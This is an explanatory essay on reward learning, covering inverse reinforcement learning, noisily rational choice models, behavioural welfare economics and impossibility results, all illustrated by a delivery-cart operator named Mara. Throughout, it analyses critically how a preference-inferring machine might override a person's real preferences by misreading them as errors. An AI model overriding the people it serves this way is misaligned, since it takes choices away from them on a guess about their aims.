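# Mistaking genuine preferences for errors when AI corrects human mistakes

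## How machines learn what people want from what they do

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers what a person wants from what the person does. Engineers use it to recommend driving routes, train robots and adjust chatbots' answers. A machine that has learned a person's aims can leave out the person's mistakes, and so serve those aims better than the person did. To do that, it has to determine which of the person's actions were mistakes, and an unusual preference can look like clumsiness or ignorance. Mistaking a real preference for an error is called misattribution. A machine that acts on a misattribution overrides the person for their own supposed good.

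### Rewards, features and demonstrations

A reward function describes what a person wants by giving each outcome or action a number, higher for better. Writing one by hand is hard even for familiar tasks. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify how the different things a driver cares about trade off. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as travel time, and had the computer look for the weights by observing an expert. Anyone whose behaviour a machine learns from, like this expert, is called a demonstrator.

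Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what a person does to the reward function behind it. Suppose Mara steers a delivery cart by remote control and can take a 4-minute route across the square or a 6-minute route by the park. She goes by the park on 9 trips out of 10. A reward function that weighs only travel time ranks the square higher, but one that also gives enough weight to another feature, such as the length of path under trees, ranks the park higher.

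The idea goes back to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control, according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Ng and Russell (2000) worked out a version for AI in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. A great many would, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among these functions, picking the one that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives.

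### The noisily rational model

Demonstrators are also inconsistent. If Mara optimised perfectly and one route were better in her eyes, she would take it every time. Most researchers therefore use a noisily rational model (many papers call it "Boltzmann-rational"), in which people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it covers many kinds of human feedback, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. In its simplest form, the probability that a person picks option c is

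P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

where R is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that some papers use the inverse quantity, 1/β, so that a large number there means an erratic person.

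A demonstration counts as a choice in this scheme because the demonstrator could have done something else. The machine has to assume what the alternatives were, because nobody lists them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to bad inferences. If stalls block the square on market days and the machine has no record of this, it will mistake Mara's detour on those days for a choice.

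Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, with no further assumptions about how that person chooses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to alternatives, such as the wider class of random-utility models common in marketing research, in which people pick the best option according to values that fluctuate at random. It argues that accurate inference will need richer accounts of limited rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the exponential form as the standard model of human decision-making, and notes that the usual methods treat β as fixed.

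With only two routes to choose from, the formula depends on nothing but the gap in reward between them:

P(park) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(park) − R(square))))

Mara takes the park nine times for every time she takes the square, so exp(β × gap) equals 9, and β × gap equals ln 9, or about 2.2. Her trips determine this product but not β or the gap separately. A β of 2.2 with a gap of 1 gives nine park trips in ten, and so does a β of 0.22 with a gap of 10. A steady operator with a mild liking for the park therefore produces the same record as an erratic one with a strong liking for it. Watching her for another year would let us estimate the 90% more precisely, but it still wouldn't separate β from the gap. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying the weights in the reward function and the scale of the noise by the same number leaves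 the choice probabilities unchanged.

Researchers usually fix β in advance, often at 1. They can instead calibrate it by asking the person to pursue a reward function that the machine already has and counting how often the person falls short. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that nobody can identify β without some such calibration.

The model does determine which route has the higher reward. Because β cannot be negative, the lower-reward option in a pair never gets more than half of the choices, however noisy the person. A machine that applies only this formula to Mara's trips will conclude that she prefers the park. Random noise can account for her one trip across the square, but not for the other nine trips. Calling those nine mistakes requires assuming a systematic fault, either in what she believes or in how she steers.

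### Why copying cannot improve on the teacher

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and learned one set of weights for all the drivers. On trips held back for testing, the predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% when the prediction was always the fastest route.

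Their method comes with a guarantee that builds on Abbeel and Ng's work. If the learner's routes contain, on average, the same amount of every feature as the demonstrator's, the learner earns the same reward as the demonstrator, provided the reward is a weighted sum of those features. This holds whatever the true weights are, so the learner doesn't need to have found the right reward function. A cart that takes the park at random on nine trips in ten serves Mara exactly as well as her own choices do, and no better, whether she likes the park, misjudges the square or keeps missing the turning.

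The essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, centres on this limit. To set aside practical obstacles, he supposes that a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers it wide open.

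He points out that machine learning normally scores a model by how well it predicts, so a model with a perfect score would drive exactly as Mara does, mistakes included. To do better than she does, the machine needs an explicit model of her mistakes that specifies which parts of her conduct to discard and which to keep. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". The usual training methods cannot supply it, because predictive accuracy doesn't show how to separate the good part of a decision from the bad. Later work turned this point into an impossibility theorem. He also doubts that anyone could simply write the error model down. People depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals in ways that a little random noise doesn't capture, and describing those departures may be no easier than describing all of human behaviour.

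The noisily rational model goes slightly beyond copying. A machine that learns Mara's reward function and then maximises it will take the park ten times out of ten, treating her one trip across the square as noise. This supports Christiano's argument, because the improvement comes entirely from the assumption that the rarer choice was the slip. That assumption may be wrong, since she may have crossed the square because she was in a hurry that day.

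Robots can sometimes outperform the people who teach them. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), experts guided a robot arm with a joystick that moved it only in a plane and required switching between modes, so their demonstrations were disjointed. The robot inferred a reward that measures progress on the task, searched for shorter paths, and finished faster than robots trained by common imitation methods. *ROVE* (2026) reports a similar result for humanoid robots under remote control. On two tasks, training guided by estimates of each action's value did better than uniform imitation of the demonstrations. Such methods will probably be needed more in future. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) predicts that robot training will rely increasingly on novices, and the quality of their demonstrations limits what a robot hand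 can learn by imitation.

These gains are real, but they depend on a model of error that the researchers supplied. They had good grounds for it, since the kinks in the arm's path clearly come from the joystick. However, the same correction might well remove a detour that an operator made on purpose to keep the arm clear of a vase.

Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, and he gives driving from one point to another as an example, but the results for driving are more mixed than that suggests. The Google Maps project learned rewards from 110 million trips. These predicted the driver's exact route on about 50% of test trips worldwide, against 39% for a rule that always picks the fastest route. Drivers therefore left the predicted fastest route more often than they followed it, and it is unclear from these figures how many did so on purpose. Before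 training, the engineers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS quality or were unusually long. Ziebart and colleagues likewise threw out about 30% of their taxi trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Such filters probably remove mostly bad data, but they are also error models applied before any learning begins, and they would discard the trip of someone who drove twice round a lake for the view.

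### What a correcting machine would do for Mara

At least three explanations fit Mara's trips, and they call for different help.

She may wrongly believe that the square is slow. Suppose she cares only about time and thinks the crowds stretch the crossing to 8 minutes. She would then expect the park to save 2 minutes, and a β of 1.1 per minute would predict that she chooses it on nine trips in ten, as she does. A machine that inferred this mistake would send the cart across the square, or just tell her how long the crossing takes.

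She may steer badly. If the turn into the square is tight, she may overshoot it on most trips and go by the park because the cart is already heading that way. In that case, the machine should make the turn for her.

Or she may prefer the park because she likes the view from the cart's camera. This would be an idiosyncratic preference, meaning a real preference that few others share or that the designers did not foresee. They may have built the machine to measure travel time but not the trees along the way. The machine should then leave her route alone and perhaps smooth the ride.

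On her own, Mara spends 58 minutes on ten trips. A machine that sends her across the square every time cuts this to 40. If she had misjudged the square or kept missing the turning, she benefits from the 18 minutes saved. If she prefers the park, the machine has taken away nine trips that she chose, each at a loss of 2.2/β in reward, to save time she was content to spend. Trip times alone would show an improvement of nearly a third in either case. And because the machine now chooses the route, Mara makes no more trips by the park, so her trips no longer provide evidence that could expose the misattribution.

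The opposite mistake is to read an error as a preference. In their work on how inverse reinforcement learning fails when its model of the person is wrong, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting their passwords. A program that learns from key-presses might infer that this person intends to reset passwords over and over. They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After she had waited six days, a model that assumed she was rational apart from random noise inferred with high confidence that she did not care about the task. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, never reached that conclusion.

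With this fault, all ten of Mara's trips go by the park and take 60 minutes. If she avoided the square only because she misjudged it, she is now 2 minutes worse off than when she steered for herself. She also no longer makes the occasional trip across the square, which was her one chance to find out that it is quicker.

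## What makes an act a mistake rather than an unusual preference

A mistake is an act that serves the person's own aims worse than another act open to them, because something went wrong between the aim and the act. A choice can therefore be bad for someone without being a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may well be right, but the child has not made a mistake, because chocolate really provides the pleasure the child wants. An unusual preference, such as Mara's liking for the view, is not a mistake either.

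### How people fall short of their own aims

Mara can fall short of her aims in at least four ways, two of which are already familiar. She makes a slip of control when she overshoots the turn into the square, and she holds a false belief when she thinks the crossing takes 8 minutes rather than 4.

In a planning failure, she has the right facts but doesn't work out what follows from them. Suppose the battery lasts 50 minutes, she has ten deliveries to make, and she wants to go by the park as often as she can. The best plan is five trips by the park and five across the square, which takes exactly 50 minutes. If she goes by the park every time without calculating the total, the cart stops on the ninth trip.

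Inattention means that a person knows something but doesn't use it when acting. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) mentions American visitors to Britain who know that traffic comes from the right, yet often look only to the left before stepping into the road. Many are injured or killed.

Slips, limited control and poor planning are execution errors. False beliefs need to be treated separately, because an act can be sensible given what the person believes.

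None of these faults affects what the person ultimately wants. Bernheim based his 2016 account of mistakes on this point. He imagines Norma, who likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and she takes the yellow one because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Her judgement about fruit is direct because fruit is what she cares about, while her judgement about boxes is indirect because a box is only a way of getting fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found faults in people's indirect judgements but never in their direct ones. If an analyst thinks Norma likes apples too much, the two disagree about what makes a good life. On this account, a machine may correct Mara's estimate of the crossing time but not her liking for trees.

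### Four standards for calling an act a mistake

To apply the definition, an observer has to determine the person's aims. Some researchers assign a task, such as reaching a goal as fast as possible, and treat any shortfall as error. Others look for inconsistency. If someone prefers the park to the square on one occasion and the reverse on another, although nothing relevant has changed, these researchers conclude that one of the choices is wrong.

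Under an informed-choice standard, an act is a mistake if the person would not have done it knowing the relevant facts. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use a demanding version in *Nudge*, their book on steering people towards better choices by changing how options are presented. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Under a reflection standard, an act is a mistake if the person would not stand by it after thinking it over.

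These standards give different answers in six cases that a machine could easily get wrong.

| Case | Assigned task | Consistency | Informed choice | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic route: Mara goes by the park for the view | Mistake, if the task is speed | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake |
| Ritual: she circles the fountain before her first delivery | Mistake, if the task is speed | No mistake | Mistake only if it rests on a false belief | No mistake, if she values it |
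| Saving effort: she takes whichever route the screen lists first | Mistake when the slower route comes first | Conflict when the order changes | Depends on whether comparing routes still costs effort | Usually no mistake |
| Caution: she takes a sure sum over a gamble that pays more on average | Mistake, if the task is to win the most on average | May conflict with her other choices | No mistake, if she knows the odds | Varies between people |
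| Habit: she avoids the square long after the roadworks there have ended | Mistake, if the task is speed | No mistake | Mistake, if the news would change her route | Mistake, unless she has come to like the park |
| Weakness of will: she plans to eat an apple and takes a chocolate bar | Depends on the task | Conflict between plan and act | No mistake, unless the standard assumes perfect self-control | Depends on when she reflects |

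Performance on a task is a fair test of error when the person shares the task's aim. Infante and colleagues accept one such case from retail energy markets, where rival suppliers sell the same product at different prices. Customers often fail to find the cheapest tariff, and it seems reasonable to call this a mistake because the ranking by price doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions. Routes can be ranked by travel time just as objectively, but Mara may not rank them that way. Outside an experiment, judging people by task performance counts any preference the designers left out as an error, so it is probably the standard most likely to cause misattribution.

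Inconsistent choices need explaining, but the inconsistency usually doesn't show which choice was wrong. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then named a price for selling it. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being told you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we still can't tell whether the higher price is too high or the lower one too low. A test for inconsistency also misses any mistake that a person makes every time, such as a visitor always looking the wrong way before crossing the road.

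Unusual caution about risk shows the same difficulty more exactly. In the Allais paradox, people face two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, weights the value u of each outcome by its probability. In both choices, the option with the smaller prize is better exactly when

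0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0)

A person who follows the theory will therefore pick the smaller prize both times or the larger prize both times. The theory doesn't say which of the two choices to change. Giving people more information doesn't help either, since they already know all the odds.

The informed-choice standard does better with habits and false beliefs, but much depends on how capable we imagine the informed person to be. Mara takes the first route on the list to save herself trouble. If we tell her both travel times but comparing routes still tires her, she may keep doing so. If we imagine her with unlimited cognitive abilities, comparing takes no effort and she always finds the better route. The demanding version of the standard would therefore treat her sensible way of saving effort as a mistake, because it leaves out the effort that comparing actually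 takes. Similarly, a person who knows all about chocolate and eats it anyway makes no mistake unless we add perfect self-control to the description, and adding it assumes that the plan was right and the craving wrong.

Relying on a person's reflection respects their own view, but the result can depend on how they reflect. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a leading version of expected utility theory, at first made the paradoxical pair of choices. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that the options within each choice differed on only 11 of them. This reduced both choices to whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched his second choice to the smaller prize and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had introduced a further choice and decided to trust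 it more than the others. Nothing shows that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict, and someone who trusted a different choice could have revised in the other direction. Experiments can test whether most people revise such choices or keep them.

Weakness of will is even harder for the reflection standard. Suppose someone prefers an apple when planning ahead and chocolate when the moment comes. We could ask which choice she would rather live by, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that she must answer before the moment comes. Her answer is therefore another choice made in advance, and cannot show that people judge better in advance. Economists often call the pull of the moment "present bias", which implies that the plan was right. Bernheim objects that people may instead over-intellectualise about the future, and suggests that economists who always side with the plan may be successful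 workaholics who want everyone else to be more like them. He makes an exception for addiction, where he and Rangel cite evidence that repeated use of a drug causes the brain's system for predicting rewards to malfunction when the person encounters reminders of the drug.

The modest form of the informed-choice standard, in which the person has better facts but no superhuman powers, seems the safest of the four for a machine that corrects people. It allows the machine to correct false beliefs and lapses of attention while leaving tastes alone. The machine still needs a way to find out what the person would choose if informed.

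### Welfare judgements from inconsistent choices

Economists have long treated a person's choices as evidence of what is good for them. Bernheim sets out three premises behind this practice: people are the best judges of their own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern those judgements, and people choose to benefit themselves. Inconsistent choices cast the most doubt on the second premise, and Bernheim and Rangel designed a method that does not require it.

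They describe a choice situation by two things. One is the set X of options, and the other is a condition d that may affect the choice but seems irrelevant to its value, such as the order of a list. The set C(X, d) contains whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation. An option x is then "unambiguously chosen" over y, written x P* y, on this condition:

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any admissible situation (X, d) that offers both x and y

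Suppose Mara takes the park route whenever the screen shows only a map, and the square whenever it also shows travel times. Neither route is unambiguously chosen, so the method gives no ranking. If we then learn that without the travel times she believes the crossing takes 8 minutes, we have grounds to set aside her map-only choices. She takes the square in all the remaining choices, so it is now unambiguously chosen.

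Bernheim and Rangel call a situation suspect if the person misperceives the options. The person may notice only a few of them, have a lapse of memory, forecast the consequences wrongly, or have learned too slowly from experience. A mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. Mara's trips by the park meet both conditions. If she had kept choosing the park after seeing the travel times, her earlier trips would not have been mistakes, even though her belief was false.

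The definition also avoids the circular reasoning that Bernheim finds in much of the literature. Researchers often identify mistakes as choices that conflict with "true preferences", and then infer the true preferences from whichever choices were not mistaken. Bernheim and Rangel instead identify mistakes using evidence other than the choices themselves. For example, someone may choose differently when part of the information comes in writing. If the room was dark or the person is blind, we have a reason to discount that choice, whatever they chose.

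The relation P* has no cycles, so it cannot rank x above y, y above z and z above x. If the person chose an option in some admissible situation, P* also cannot rank anything else available there above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this second property makes fewer distinctions than P*.

As a tradeoff, the method often gives no definite answer. If someone valued a mug at $3.12 in one admissible situation and at $7.12 in another, we could say only that it is worth between those two amounts to them. The method can rank fewer options when a person's choices conflict more.

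This caution sets it apart from the noisily rational model, which ranks the park higher because Mara takes that route on nine trips in ten. If we apply P* strictly, her one trip across the square leaves the two routes unranked. Bernheim and Rangel consider following a person's usual choice and ignoring the exceptions, but they object that there are many ways to count how often someone chooses something, and that a rare situation may be the one in which the person chooses best. If the screen showed travel times on only one day in ten, Mara's single trip across the square could be her only informed choice.

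### The dispute over preference purification

Many economists want more than a partial ranking. They try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and to use that as the measure of the person's welfare. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this "preference purification". The argument for it has four premises:

1. People's choices depend on features of the situation that have no bearing on their aims.
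2. This happens because their attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control is limited.
3. Without these limits, each person would have a complete ranking of the options that stayed the same across situations.
4. That ranking would be the person's own judgement, so satisfying it makes them better off by their own standards.

Nobody in the debate disputes that choices depend on context in this way. The critics' main argument against attributing this to limited mental abilities uses the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Joe, an ordinary customer, takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect reasoning, memory, information and self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy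 the cake. If these considerations don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is in front. His choices can therefore depend on context just as Joe's do, even though his mental abilities are not limited.

The same case weakens the assumption that a complete ranking exists. Even Hausman, who defends purification, denies that sound reasoning always produces one. If a rational person had to rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and that ranking would not be evidence of what Joe wanted all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell, and that this agent has no known basis in psychology.

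They also criticise a statistical version of the method that closely resembles what a reward-learning machine might do. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Their method fits a model that includes distorted probability weights, then removes the distortions to obtain "corrected" preferences. In the Allais paradox, this correction treats people as though they had misjudged the odds. But they were told the odds, and someone who has just been told that a chance is 1% presumably believes it. The model may predict choices well without describing any error that people made.

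Infante and colleagues would still allow the doctor to use the method if she regards it as "regularisation", which means tidying inconsistent data to fit a model she can work with, without claiming to have found the patient's real preferences. A machine could treat Mara's trips the same way, but it would then have no basis for telling her she had been wrong.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. His example is a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one. We can say that she would choose fruit over cake if fully rational, because that choice fits her other attitudes, and we need no theory of the mental process that would produce it. His reply is convincing for this woman, whose concern,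 knowledge and regret all favour fruit, but less convincing for Joe, who may have no attitude that favours either.

Bernheim concedes much more to the critics. He doubts that people have a complete set of preferences before they have to choose. Someone may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite without any overall sense of how well life is going. They weigh these things against each other only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights may change with the context. But he keeps the idea of a mistake, which for him requires only that the person misunderstood what an option would lead to. In a later article, *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), Bernheim answers further criticisms by Sugden and identifies limitations in Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people. That alternative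 would also be of limited use to a machine that has to pick a single route for Mara.

The critics therefore have a strong case against assuming that everyone has a complete hidden ranking, but a much weaker one against the idea that choices can be mistaken. Mara's belief that the crossing takes 8 minutes is false whether or not she has such a ranking, and she can confirm that it changed her route. When a person has all the relevant facts and their choices still change with how the options are presented, any "real" preference a machine attributes to them is probably a guess.

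### When there is no settled preference

Sometimes an act may reflect neither a mistake nor a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. They divide the ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a confusing task. Only the fourth kind expresses genuine preferences, and even these may not be fully settled.

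They looked for people who had contradicted themselves in two existing sets of ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

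These figures describe only cases that the researchers selected for inconsistency, so they don't show that most ratings express no real preference. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gave people anything to have a preference about. The researchers accept that inconsistent choices can still reflect a weak preference worth learning from, such as when someone picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts.

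The second set, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons between requests that meant the same thing in different words, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them.

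Removing the least consistent people from the data could also mistake genuine preferences for errors. The less consistent half rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and leaving out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If some of those people were inconsistent but sincerely more permissive, the filter would remove a real difference in values along with the noise. People who rate almost everything near 100 also have less room to contradict themselves, so some of the 13-point gap may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

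A machine can misinterpret a person's answers even when they are consistent. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own reading consistently. Asking each of them again would reveal no errors, but a machine built on the assumption that they were answering the same question could mistake their disagreement for noise.

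The same problem could arise with Mara. If she has never cared which way the cart goes and just takes the first route on the screen, a machine would be wrong to interpret her trips by the park as either a preference or an error. If the machine also decides the order in which the routes are listed, it may be causing the pattern it learns from.

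## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

However long the machine records Mara's trips without changing the list of routes, some explanations of her behaviour will fit the record equally well but require opposite kinds of help.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Measure reward in minutes, so that each extra minute of travel lowers the reward by 1, and keep β at 1.1 per minute. Mara's false belief that the square takes 8 minutes gave the park an advantage of 2. Suppose instead that she knows the square takes 4 minutes but values the park at 4 minutes. She then compares −6 + 4 = −2 for the park with −4 for the square. The gap is again 2, so in both cases

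P(park) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1 × 2)) ≈ 0.90

A machine could start with a prior, meaning a degree of confidence it has before seeing any evidence. Suppose its designers know that operators often misjudge crowds, and set the odds at 95 to 5 in favour of error. After n trips, k of them by the park, Bayes' rule gives

odds of error to preference = (95/5) × (0.90/0.90)^k × (0.10/0.10)^(n−k) = 19

The odds that Mara is in error are 19 to 1 before the first trip and still 19 to 1 after ten thousand trips. If she is in error, the square is 2 minutes better for her than the park, and if she has a preference, it is 2 minutes worse. The square's expected advantage is therefore 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 minutes per trip, so the machine overrides her. If the prior odds were reversed, it would leave her alone after the same trips.

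The prior may be good. If 95 of every 100 operators who drive like Mara have misjudged the square, the machine helps 95 people and harms 5. But it assigns all 100 the same probability of being mistaken, and watching them for longer won't help it identify the 5 who aren't.

We could show Mara the travel times and see whether she changes her route, since the two explanations predict different responses. But we would still need an assumption to interpret the result. If she keeps going by the park, she may like the park, or she may not believe the travel times.

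### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result that covers experiments of this kind too. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Behaviour here means a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. The three are related by

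p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function that satisfy this equation are "compatible" with the policy. Mara's case has at least two compatible pairs. In one, the reward is for speed and the planner misjudges the square. In another, the reward is for speed and trees, and the planner is accurate.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has complete information about a person's policy and how the world works. This includes what Mara would do if someone showed her the travel times, so watching her would add nothing. Their proofs use policies in which a person always does the same thing in the same situation, so we assume for now that Mara goes by the park every time.

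Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. For example, Mara could want only flat tyres and still go by the park if her planner were incompetent enough.

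The possible harm is large. A policy's regret is the reward it misses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Every reward function is compatible with Mara's behaviour, so the machine can't rule that one out.

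This problem is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found when they assumed optimal behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economics and machine learning infer preferences, Rawat and Rust (2026) still count the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour among the basic challenges of both fields. But much of that ambiguity is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that once we fix the decision model, the dynamics and the rate at which future rewards lose value, behaviour determines the reward function up to "shaping". Shaping adds reward for reaching a place and subtracts it again for leaving. If we credit Mara with 3 minutes when she enters the square and take back 3 when she leaves, every trip has the same total as before, apart from any discounting of later rewards.

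In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by such harmless changes. These changes are shaping, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. A machine that found any of these reward functions would give Mara the same help. But if the machine doesn't know Mara's planner, it may infer a reward function that reverses the ranking, and seeing her in more situations does not necessarily correct this.

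### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't eliminate a planner that ignores what the person wants, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

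They construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy without explaining it. They also show that anyone who has a plausible account of a person can reverse the signs in it and get another account that fits just as well. Applied to Mara, the four are:

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every action has a reward of 0 | She goes by the park regardless of what she wants | Anything |
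| Always right | To do what she does, which earns 1, while any other action earns 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy her, including her mistakes |
| Always wrong | To avoid what she does, which earns −1, while any other action earns 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what she does |
| Sign-reversed | The opposite of a plausible account, such as the slowest trips possible | She takes the route she expects to serve her aims worst | Make every trip as slow as possible |

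The argument that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest has three steps:

1. Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so the policy is not much more complex than the simplest pair.
2. A short addition to a program for the policy produces each degenerate pair. For the indifferent account, it only has to supply a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore it.
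3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is.

The sign-reversed account uses the negative of a planner, defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair produces the same behaviour as the original. The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish what Mara wants from its exact opposite.

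The proofs of these results require a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct account of Mara is the single symbol 0 and every other account is very long, but they would need to know the correct account first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the account people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A reasonable account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference the account would have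 to include. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what is irrational, and even changing the order of questions can alter how someone assesses their own values. A reasonable account therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour does not. Thousands of years of work on human rationality have also produced no simple method for getting from behaviour to preferences, which they consider suggestive but not proof.

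If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate accounts over the reasonable one. The usual simplicity prior halves an account's weight for each extra bit in its program, so an account 100 bits longer than another starts with about 10³⁰ times less weight. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable account only ties with the degenerate ones on simplicity. The result about reversed signs holds either way.

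That result has a small gap, because "comparable" complexity allows a fixed difference in length. If the minus signs add 10 bits, the reversed account would start with about a thousandth of the weight of the original. But the proof doesn't establish which of the two is shorter. A programmer could describe Mara just as naturally by the penalties she avoids as by the rewards she seeks, so relying on program length to get the sign right would be risky.

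Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the indifferent account, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function also favours that account, since its reward is always zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the account in which Mara is always right. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them, such as a Mara who is indifferent on weekdays and always right at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that no form of simplicity seems to be enough, but they are generalising from examples and have not proved it.

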